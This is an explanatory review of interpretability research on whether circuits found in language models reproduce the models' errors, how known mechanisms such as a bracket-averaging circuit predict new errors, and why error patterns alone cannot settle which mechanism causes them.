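The other tasks test whether the problem is just that errors are rare. In the docstring task, a small transformer reads a Python function and a partial description of its arguments, and has to pick the next argument from 14 candidates. It was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts.

With mean ablation, the manual docstring circuit reproduced 77.1 percent of the model's correct answers and 35.8 percent of its errors. Resample ablation reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mostly because the share of correct answers reproduced fell to 47.2 percent. A small gap can therefore mean that the circuit reproduces both kinds of answer poorly.

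EAP-IG was an exception. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuit matched 69.4 percent of the errors and 65.6 percent of the right answers. Random guessing would match only about 7 percent, so the circuit must have kept much of what produces the errors. Yet its faithfulness was 0.651, the lowest of any docstring circuit. The manual circuit reproduced about half as many errors but scored 1.017, so choosing between the two by faithfulness would have favored the manual circuit.

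Zhang and colleagues also used multiple-choice science questions from the interpretability benchmark *MIB*. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4 percent of the harder questions wrong in the data used to find its circuits. Even with that many errors in the data, a circuit with 1 percent of the edges matched 80.3 percent of the model's correct answers but only 54.4 percent of its wrong ones.

Errors can also be given more weight in the circuit search. In a follow-up on the name task, Zhang and colleagues gave them half of the total weight when running ACDC. Average error agreement rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but correct agreement fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, a circuit with these rates would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Using 500 errors and 500 correct prompts in the search gave similar results, with 44.2 percent error agreement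 and 91.4 percent correct agreement.

### Matching by margin

When a model makes an error, its top two logits are often close together, so a small disturbance can change its answer. A circuit might therefore fail to reproduce errors just because the logits are close. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose gap between the top two logits was within 0.1 of the error's. If small gaps explain why the circuit reproduces errors less often than correct answers, it should fail on just as many of these matched correct answers.

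On some multiple-choice questions, differences in margin accounted for the gap between how often a circuit reproduced the model's right answers and how often it reproduced its errors. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2 percent of Llama-3.1 8B's edges reproduced 80.0 percent of all right answers, but only 46.7 percent of those with margins similar to the errors'. It reproduced 54.9 percent of the errors, so it did no worse on errors than on right answers with similar margins. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained in circuits with 5 to 20 percent of the edges.

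Closeness explains very little of the gap on the name task. After matching for closeness, the manual circuit still agreed with 94.9 percent of the right answers and 14.8 percent of the errors. EAP-IG's gap narrowed from 57.4 to 39.5 points.

Margin matching doesn't rule out a constant bias, where ablation shifts every margin towards the recipient's name. Close wrong answers would then become right, while close right answers would stay right. Correcting for a constant bias helps in some circuits. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions, adding a fixed number to each option's logit raised a circuit's error agreement from 38.5 to 62.8 percent and its correct agreement from 59.3 to 70.3 percent. The name-prediction circuit needed a separate test for this bias.

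### Restoring the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues searched for what the manual name-prediction circuit had left out. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each the output of one head at one position in the sentence. They used gradients to identify promising candidates, then tested these by restoring them. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalised those that lost correct answers or made the circuit larger. It ended with 63 additions.

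They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, and compared it with two controls. One added randomly chosen outputs with a similar structure. The other, a logit-shift control, kept the original circuit and moved every answer towards the subject's name by a constant. They chose the constant so that the shifted circuit would keep about as many right answers as the extended one.

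| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Extended | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| Random additions | 29.3% (median) | not given |
| Shift towards the subject | 20.4% | 98.93% |

The best random extension reached 41.3 percent, so about a quarter of the improvement might come from restoring almost any similar set of outputs. The rest depends on which outputs the researchers restore. The shift's weak result shows that most of the missing errors don't come from a constant bias toward one answer. Comparing the extended circuit with random extensions and the shift is a stricter test than comparing it only with the original circuit. When Zhang and colleagues took replacement activations from error prompts, error agreement also rose, but a simple shift did at least as well.

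The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit did, but lost 106 right answers. Even this small drop in correct agreement matters because the model gets only 169 of the 26,000 prompts wrong, while the extended circuit gives the wrong name on about 445. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers' limit of 0.5. The extension is therefore better at reproducing known errors than at identifying which prompts the model will get wrong.

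### Two omitted computations

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions produced the 137 recovered errors. One error occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is Sara, but the model prefers Courtney.

In the first computation, information from the object's position changes the signal from the subject-inhibition heads. The name movers' queries then match Courtney better, and these heads copy the wrong name. To test this, the researchers patched the changed signal from the extended circuit into the name movers' queries in the original one. This change alone made the original circuit give the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts, so the name movers were working as usual but on a misleading input.

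A second experiment tested the role of the object word. The researchers replaced only the information that the added heads took from the object's position with the corresponding information from a prompt whose object was "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they repeated the swap but held the subject-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore goes through the subject-inhibition heads, but some must take another route, because the other 39 corrections remained.

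The swap doesn't show which property of the object matters. "Bone" and "snack" differ in meaning and in how often they follow "gave a". Trying many replacement words would help separate these possibilities. Swapping objects in correctly answered prompts with small margins would show how easily any change of object flips an answer.

In the second computation, five heads in the first layer act at the recipient's name and change the keys that later heads use to find it. As a result, the ordinary name movers retrieve the correct name less strongly and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly, and both changes favour the subject. Patching the changed keys at the recipient's name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at other positions reproduced none.

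One patch reproduces 120 of the 137 errors and the other reproduces 35. These counts add up to 155, so at least 18 errors can arise from either change alone. There may be no single answer to which change caused such an error.

The object's importance also fits the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces. Some computation outside the original circuit seems to depend on the object. This computation may help the model answer some prompts correctly and cause errors on others, but neither study shows that the same components produce both effects.

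Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found an even larger effect of the object in GPT-2 Small. On 300 name prompts, the model failed on 93.3 percent of those where the object was "the keys" and 7.5 percent of the rest. But they counted any first word other than the recipient's name as a failure. "The" is a natural continuation of "gave the keys to", so many of these failures may not involve the wrong name.

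The internal feature most strongly associated with failure in their study responded to cryptographic keys. Removing it barely changed accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7 percent to 4.4, so the result doesn't support the explanation that the model failed because it confused two meanings of "keys". Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence for their account because changing the computation they proposed changed the answers.

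### Whether a circuit should cover errors

One could object that these circuits were never claimed to explain errors. Wang and colleagues define a faithful circuit as one that performs the task as well as the whole model, and by that standard a circuit that gets more answers right than the model has hardly failed. Explaining how a model gets answers right doesn't necessarily explain its errors, just as explaining how the heart pumps blood doesn't necessarily explain heart attacks.

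Researchers also often remove errors before they start their analysis. For a task about naming categories, Hanna and colleagues excluded prompts on which GPT-2 Small did poorly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for circuits using only prompts on which the model succeeds, and chooses 500 with large margins. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) checks whether a model answers correctly often enough before searching. This is reasonable because if a model can't do a task, its correct answers may be lucky guesses, and there may be no method to find.

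*MIB* distinguishes two goals for a circuit. One is to find components that help the model do the task, and the other is to find everything that affects its answers, including components that make them worse. For the second goal, the benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so a score of zero is perfect. But this score uses average margins, so it can look good even when a circuit doesn't reproduce the model's errors. Gemma's circuits for the harder science questions scored 0.055, despite the gap in agreement at small sizes. Circuits with more than a fifth of the model's edges account for 80 percent of the score, which makes poor small circuits easy to overlook.

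*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a test in which the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other, so a circuit is penalised for doing too well. This test is better suited to evaluating explanations of errors, but it pools all prompts, so when fewer than 1 percent of answers are wrong, they barely affect the result. Reporting how often the circuit agrees with the model separately for correct and wrong answers is simpler and harder to misread.

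Zhang and colleagues conclude that a circuit must reproduce a model's errors to explain its behaviour, but that reproducing them isn't enough. This requirement seems right for a circuit meant to explain how the model chooses its answers, but too strict for one meant only to show that certain heads can do the task. A circuit that meets only the weaker standard can mislead someone trying to diagnose a mistake. On 85 percent of GPT-2 Small's errors in the name task, the manual circuit gives the correct name, so studying that circuit alone can't reveal why the model gave the wrong one.

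The second half matters because a circuit can give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason. With two possible answers, random disturbances will reproduce many errors, and a shift towards the subject's name will reproduce some more. Agreement rates are therefore not enough without the patching experiments, which provide good evidence about the 137 recovered errors. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the same computations cause errors in other tasks.

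A circuit found from correct answers can help explain errors if the model fails to use it. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) locates circuits for sums written in digits and measures how strongly models use them when the same sums are written in words. When a model hardly used the circuit, its accuracy was close to zero. Stronger use made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. Low use is therefore a plausible explanation for some errors, but errors that occur when the circuit is active need another explanation.

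## Predicting new errors from a known mechanism

An explanation can fit the errors it was based on without being right. The extended name-prediction circuit, for example, reproduced most of GPT-2 Small's errors but also made many that the model did not. A stricter check is to use the mechanism to predict, before running the model, which new inputs it will get wrong and whether the errors will be false positives or false negatives.

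Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their hypothetical example, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and a neuron makes the model choose masculine words when translating into Spanish. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men. Both descriptions fit the training data perfectly, but only the second predicts that the neuron will respond to a male nurse.

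A useful prediction also includes the inputs that should not cause errors. Unusual inputs disrupt models in many ways, so a prediction that a model will fail on one can easily come true even if the proposed mechanism didn't cause the failure.

### A circuit that averages brackets

The clearest case comes from the models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. Most of the weights in these transformers are zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest), so each neuron has only a few connections and researchers can trace them by hand. In one task, the model has to close a Python list with `]` if the list is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The circuit for this works in three steps:

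1. The vector for each opening bracket carries a signal that marks it as one.
2. A head in layer 2 averages this signal over all the tokens so far. It gives every token nearly the same weight, whatever the token is.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. Above the threshold, it pushes the answer towards `]]`. Below it, nearly all of its attention goes to a sink, a built-in option that absorbs attention, and it adds almost nothing.

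The average measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets. This share is a good guide to nesting when texts have similar lengths and contain no other brackets, but it should fail when either condition is not met.

Here is a simplified version with an invented threshold of 0.15. "Nested" is the positive answer.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
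| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat | right |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested | right |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | flat | false negative |
| Short flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | nested | false positive |
| Long nested list after two such comments | 4 | 24 | 0.17 | nested | right |

One mechanism therefore produces both kinds of error. With two opening brackets, the average drops below 0.15 once there are 14 tokens, so adding ordinary tokens should cause false negatives on nested lists and remove false positives on flat lists with a stray bracket. More strangely, adding stray brackets to a long nested list should correct the answer (last row).

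Moving the threshold would not fix the circuit, because the long nested list and the short flat list both have an average of 0.10.

### Testing the two attacks

Gao and colleagues tried both attacks on real models. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. The opposite error, closing a long nested list with a single `]`, occurred in the whole model as well as the extracted circuit, and it closely followed the strength of the averaged signal.

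Failure on long lists would be weak evidence for the averaging account by itself, because many faults get worse with length. Poorly fitted vectors for late positions, the rival explanation in the first section, would also cause it. But most of the models in the study have no position vectors, and if the bracket model is one of these, that explanation is ruled out. Poorly fitted vectors also wouldn't explain why a bracket in a comment causes the opposite error, whereas the averaging account predicts both errors.

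The long-list attack also worked on dense transformers (ordinary models, in which most weights are not zero) of similar ability. These models may use the same kind of average, or they may struggle with long lists for another reason. Trying the comment attack on them and checking whether a similar signal weakens as the list grows would help determine which explanation is right.

The three-step description omits another attention layer that also writes to the part of the residual stream that holds the average. Gao and colleagues removed this second layer and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. To test this simplification, they replaced the second layer's contribution with a multiple of the first layer's, plus a constant. This raised the model's loss on its training data by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The second layer therefore seems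 mostly to amplify the first layer's output. Omitting it doesn't change the direction of the predicted errors, but would matter when calculating the exact length at which the model starts to fail.

### Circuits that make the wrong predictions

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. They found each circuit by pruning, an automatic search for a small set of parts that can do the task when the other parts are held at their average outputs. In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program applied the method to models trained on simple stories and found that the resulting circuits can misrepresent the model.

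The model normally continues a phrase such as "when Leo ran," with the pronoun that matches the name. As a test, the researcher used the pruning method to look for a circuit that did a nonsense task instead, continuing with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 percent accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the method finds real abilities more easily, but it can also build a circuit for a task the model doesn't normally perform.

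Pruning also changed how components behaved inside the circuits for real tasks. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and got the right answer only because the remaining parts of its output were almost zero everywhere except at names. Some neurons responded to different things after pruning.

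A third test compared predictions about new inputs. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to continue with "him", the pronoun for the first person. The researcher pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On those prompts, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

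The full model was right on 81 percent of same-gender prompts, not much below its 89 percent on the others. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that did well enough on the prompts used for pruning, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. Anyone who trusted such a circuit would have predicted that the full model would get nearly all same-gender prompts wrong.

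Pruning can go wrong in this way because it searches a huge number of possible removals, including combinations whose side effects happen to cancel out. Normalisation can also help a poor circuit, because removing most of the network shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation scales up what is left, turning a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. Holding the scaling at its original level made the circuits larger, and it improved their performance on same-gender prompts in the bigger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

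This replication replaced the removed parts with zeros instead of their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. It also didn't examine the bracket task, where the long-list attack changed the whole model's answers. That evidence therefore doesn't depend on the pruned circuit behaving like the model. Without the attack, the circuit's small size and tidy steps would be much weaker evidence.

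### Errors near a threshold

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a small transformer and challenged others to work out the rule behind its training labels and how the network computed its answers. The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112, followed by a fixed token, and the answer is 0 or 1. The correct answers for all 12,769 possible inputs form a 113-by-113 black-and-white picture. The network answers 98.6 percent of the inputs correctly, leaving about 180 errors.

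Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained most of the network's behaviour with two filters. Each filter adds a value for the first number to a value for the second and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The network answers 1 if the input passes both. They first simplified the network by fixing every head's attention at its average. The simplified network was 92.7 percent accurate, and the two filters matched 97.9 percent of its answers.

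One hypothesis was that changes in attention between inputs were mostly noise that the full network had learned to correct for. If so, holding attention constant would shift each filter's total slightly, and the simplified network should make errors only where a total was already close to its threshold. When plotted, the errors did occur close to the threshold.

This prediction was easy to satisfy, because almost any small disturbance changes the answers nearest a threshold first. A stricter prediction follows from the logic of "and". An input just above both thresholds can only become a false negative. An input just below one threshold can become a false positive if it passes the other, but if it clearly fails the other, it should still be rejected despite being close to a threshold.

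The prediction also concerned the simplified network's roughly 930 errors, most of which the simplification had caused. Casper accepted the explanation overall but objected that it did not account for the original network's errors. These seemed to occur only near curved boundaries in the picture, while the network had learned an irregular pattern of horizontal bars very well.

A later analysis by someone else came a little closer to answering Casper, finding that the attention was useful. With six of the eight heads fixed and two free to vary, the network matched the original's answer on 98.9 percent of inputs, compared with 92.9 percent when all eight were fixed. The second input number also seemed to reach the final position less clearly than the first. A simple classifier could recover the first from the residual stream every time, but the second only 78 percent of the time.

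In the picture, the first number selects a row and the second selects a place along it. If the network represents the row precisely but the place imprecisely, it should make errors only in rows where the answer changes partway along. The results fit this prediction. The network made no errors in rows with a single answer, some in rows with one change, and more in rows with two. But the analyst did not independently test the proposed mechanism, and it is still unclear why curved boundaries cause so many errors.

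### Repeated letters in copying models

Another set of small models shows how reading a network's weights can reveal a rare weakness. The models had one or two attention layers and no feed-forward neurons. They learned to continue sequences in which a block of six random letters was repeated four times, such as `ABCDEFABCDEF...`.

The researcher who trained them noticed that the direct path from a token's vector to the output lowers the score of the letter that has just appeared. This helps on random blocks, where the next letter is the same only about once in 26 times. But it should reduce accuracy on blocks such as `AABBCC`, where each letter appears twice in a row. Only one random block in 17,576 has this form, so an ordinary test would almost never include one.

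As predicted, the loss was higher on these sequences. It rose from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model and from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model whose keys also carried information from the previous token. However, repeated letters could also raise the loss in another way, because a model that looks up what followed the current letter earlier will find both `A` and `B` after `A` in `AABBCC`. Cancelling the direct path's effect on the current letter would show how much of the increase that effect causes.

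A second prediction concerned sequences that contain two different blocks. From their attention patterns, the two-layer model should go on to repeat the first block and the one-layer model the second. The loss is lower when a model finds a continuation more likely:

| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Repeats the second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

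Each model preferred the predicted continuation, though the one-layer model's preference was slight. This difference would have been hard to predict from their losses on ordinary sequences, which were 1.24 and 1.40.

### An illusion about line length

Researchers can also predict an error in a large production model from its mechanism without fully understanding the model's computation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model isn't given the length of each token, so it has to estimate how many characters it has written since the last line break.

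Several early heads share this work. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the previous line break, then gradually spreads its attention over more recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output converts this token count into characters, at about four per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

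Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the same heads in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to code, the symbol `@@` separates a header from the code after it. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to `@@` instead. This suggested that adding `@@` to ordinary prose would disrupt how the model tracks line length.

Inserting `@@` caused the predicted error. In the original passage, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. With `@@` inserted and the line length unchanged, it no longer predicted a line break, and the heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the `@@`. This is a false negative if "start a new line" is the positive answer.

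To test whether any inserted characters would have the same effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs in the same two places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols, such as `}}` and `>>`. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to affect the prediction more.

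The illusion also worked when the model was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Its answer seemed to depend on the length of the text after `@@`, as it should if the model starts counting from there. A stricter test would be to predict the miscount in characters and compare it with the line length at which the model starts a new line.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

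The predictions so far concern which inputs will mislead a single network. Li and colleagues instead asked which of their 270 parentheses models would fail on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting. All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary strings. Every test string was unbalanced, so any error on the test had to be a false positive.

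They looked at where each head attends from the end marker, using only ordinary strings. Some heads separate the positions where the depth is below zero from the rest, giving every position in one group more attention than any position in the other. They called a head depth-sensitive if it did this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both kinds of position. No head in a first layer qualified, which may be why the one-layer models never learned the nesting rule.

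Li and colleagues predicted that a model with at least one depth-sensitive head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the incorrectly nested strings. But only 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. The absence of a depth-sensitive head is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model follows the rule than its presence is, perhaps because a model can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention, as in the averaging scheme from the first section.

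The next test was on models that had played no part in fitting the predictor. The scores below are AUCs. In the second column, Li and colleagues held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights:

| Prediction based on | Random held-out models | Models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-sensitive heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
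| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models are available for comparison, the training settings alone are the best predictor, and there is no need to examine the model's internals. When the settings are unfamiliar, they are almost useless for prediction, but the attention patterns still help. The general statistics did slightly better than the depth-sensitive heads, even though they aren't defined in terms of nesting, so a researcher can make the prediction without having identified the right concept.

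The method carried over less well to 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a cruder rule moves "doesn't" because it comes first. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary verb. Of the 59 models with such a head, about 76 percent followed the correct rule. The published figures imply that about 67 percent of all 79 models did, so models with such a head were only modestly more likely than average to follow it.

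### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the depth-sensitive heads carry out the nesting rule, by forcing every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier tokens. The result depended on the type of head:

- Violation-detecting heads attend more to positions where the depth is below zero. Models with these heads became worse at rejecting incorrectly nested strings.
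- Sign-matching heads attend to dips below zero if the string ends below zero, and to the other positions if it doesn't. Models with these heads became better at rejecting incorrectly nested strings.

Ablating heads one at a time or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern had weaker effects in the same directions. Models with sign-matching heads are therefore more likely to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads make them follow it less well.

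A possible reason is that the test strings all end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends to everything except the dips below zero, which are the only evidence that the string is unbalanced. Such a head could still be a good predictor because it can't sort positions by depth unless earlier parts of the network have computed something like depth. Its presence would then suggest that the model tracks nesting, regardless of how the head uses that information. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

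A model with a sign-matching head will probably make fewer false positives than a model without one, but the head seems to cause some of the false positives that remain. Someone who tried to correct errors by strengthening the head, because models with one tend to perform better, would make the model worse.

Testing the heads only on ordinary strings would not have revealed these effects. Making attention uniform on those strings lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6 percent, and this drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on incorrectly nested strings. A quarter of the heads that behaved as sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring the dips on the test strings. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

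Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's behaviour is worthwhile even when the predictor doesn't cause that behaviour. That seems right for deciding whether to trust a model on unfamiliar inputs, but explaining a particular error still requires an intervention, ideally on the kind of input where the error occurs.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Causal evidence can also improve predictions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from mechanisms that Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses when it answers correctly. They then checked whether the model still used them on unfamiliar prompts, and predicted a wrong answer when it didn't.

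In the name-prediction task, for example, the model has to determine whether the right answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Huang and colleagues located the part of the residual stream that encodes this choice. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the first name. They copy the signal from that run into runs on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the signal encodes "first name", the model should output the first name in those prompts too. If it often doesn't, the original answer probably didn't come from the usual mechanism. The check doesn't require the correct answer to the new prompt.

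Huang and colleagues tried this on five tasks, with two changes to the prompts in each. They compared it with the model's own confidence and with a classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives three of the ten comparisons, again as AUCs:

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Copying the signal | Best confidence score | Classifier at the last token |
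|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names task in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price comparison with another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Instruction-following task with increased length | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Copying the signal gave the best predictions in eight of the ten comparisons. A classifier can be misleading because the pattern it detects may not hold on new prompts. On the price task, the classifier scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, so it was detecting something that accompanied wrong answers there, but the connection mostly disappeared when the currency format changed.

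The method is weaker when researchers know only part of the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. It also takes many extra runs for each answer, and researchers can't use it to predict in advance which inputs the model will get wrong, because it needs the model's internal state on each one. By contrast, anyone can use the account of the bracket circuit to write a misleading comment before running the model.

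Huang and colleagues also found the reverse of the sign-matching heads: signals in early layers that had a strong causal effect on the answer but were poor at predicting whether it would be right. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it gets the answer right. Similarly, the circuit can't work without the signal that marks opening brackets, but that signal could be just as accurate on a nested list that is too long for the model to handle as on one it gets right.

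## What patterns of error cannot show about causes

Correctly predicting new errors is a hard test for a proposed mechanism, but a different mechanism may predict the same errors. Researchers can also create a false impression of a cause by how they group, select and label the errors.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

Suppose one model labels strings of six parentheses as balanced or unbalanced by comparing the numbers of opening and closing symbols. Another has memorised the answers that this rule gives for all 64 strings. Both models accept the same 15 unbalanced strings, so they have the same confusion matrix, the same error rate in every bucket and the same response to every edit that keeps the length at six, and these answers cannot show which model produced them.

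Longer strings can distinguish the counting model from the table. At length 8, the counting model still accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the table has no entry. A complete table also becomes implausible as strings get longer, since there are about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 parentheses. But a model could count parentheses in long strings and look up a few common short ones, and tests on long strings would miss the lookup.

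Interventions narrow the choice further, though they may not settle it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every circuit that gives the right answers on its own, then every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. There were 85 circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations.
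- They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that match the algorithm's intermediate steps, even when their values are swapped between inputs. There were 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The 159 matches are the more serious problem, because swapping values tests the intact network, whereas a circuit that works on its own may not be what the network uses. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so richer tasks may rule out more of them. It is unknown whether this would solve the problem in large models.

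At least part of the problem appears in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a sub-network that could do the name-prediction task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sub-networks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every test prompt right. They conclude that a circuit is not the only valid way to do the task. However, a search this flexible can assemble a working sub-network from parts that the model doesn't normally combine, as happened with the pruned circuits in the previous section. The result is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-2 could use either sub-network than that it does.

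Researchers' choices also affect which circuit they find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### Attention patterns on bracket languages

An attention head's pattern often seems to show the model's algorithm directly. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does, using strings with two kinds of bracket nested up to four deep. The obvious way to choose a closing bracket is to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do this.

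Wen and colleagues' two-layer models were all at least 97 percent accurate, but most didn't show this pattern. Attention differed almost as much between training runs as between random patterns, by an average of 2.20 to 2.27 on their measure compared with 2.85. Wen and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task at any length while attending equally to every earlier symbol. Models they trained with attention fixed this way were more than 99 percent accurate.

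The absence of a head that attends to the open bracket is therefore not evidence that a model fails to track nesting. Wen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of these models, perfect performance at every length requires the effects of two matching brackets on later predictions to cancel out. Models that came closer to this did better on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long as those in training. The long strings thus revealed differences between models that accuracy on short strings had not shown. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component at a time, but they don't rule out understanding a whole circuit.

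Two explanations that make the same predictions and support the same interventions may still disagree about a planned repair. Correcting the entry for `())(()` would fix one error in the memorised table and leave the other 14, while adding a check for dips to the counting model would fix all 15. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that it doesn't matter which of two such explanations is true, which is reasonable when the explanations also agree about the repair.

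### Several causes in one bucket

Suppose a bucket contains 100 errors. Head A causes half of them and head B causes the other half:

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Margin | Margin without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 errors | −1.6 | 0 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| 50 errors | 0 | −1.6 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average | −0.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

No error in the bucket involves both heads, and removing head A corrects half of the errors and has no effect on the rest. The averages don't show this. Each head contributes −0.8 on average, and removing A makes the average margin positive, which suggests that both heads contribute to every error and that removing A would correct a typical one.

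Averages cause the same problem in circuit searches, which usually average each connection's importance over a whole dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks in equal parts. One was addition. The other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one box contains. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B (1 is a perfect match):

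| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture seems to be mostly two circuits joined together, even though it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Of its connections, 15 percent were also in the addition circuit alone, 55 percent in the entity-binding circuit alone, 28 percent in both and 2 percent in neither.

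A single task can hide a similar mixture. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing details such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, checking whether the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

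Rai and colleagues tried to separate such cases automatically by measuring which connections mattered for each prompt and grouping prompts with similar results. This completely separated different tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The researchers also set the number of groups when sorting variants of one task, and that number is not known for a set of unexplained errors.

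These experiments used tasks that the models performed reasonably well on, so they don't show how often errors have mixed causes. They are a reason, though, to plot the effect of an ablation on each error separately. In the example with heads A and B, the plot for removing A would show two clusters, one at 0 and one at +1.6, and removing B would swap which errors fall in each cluster.

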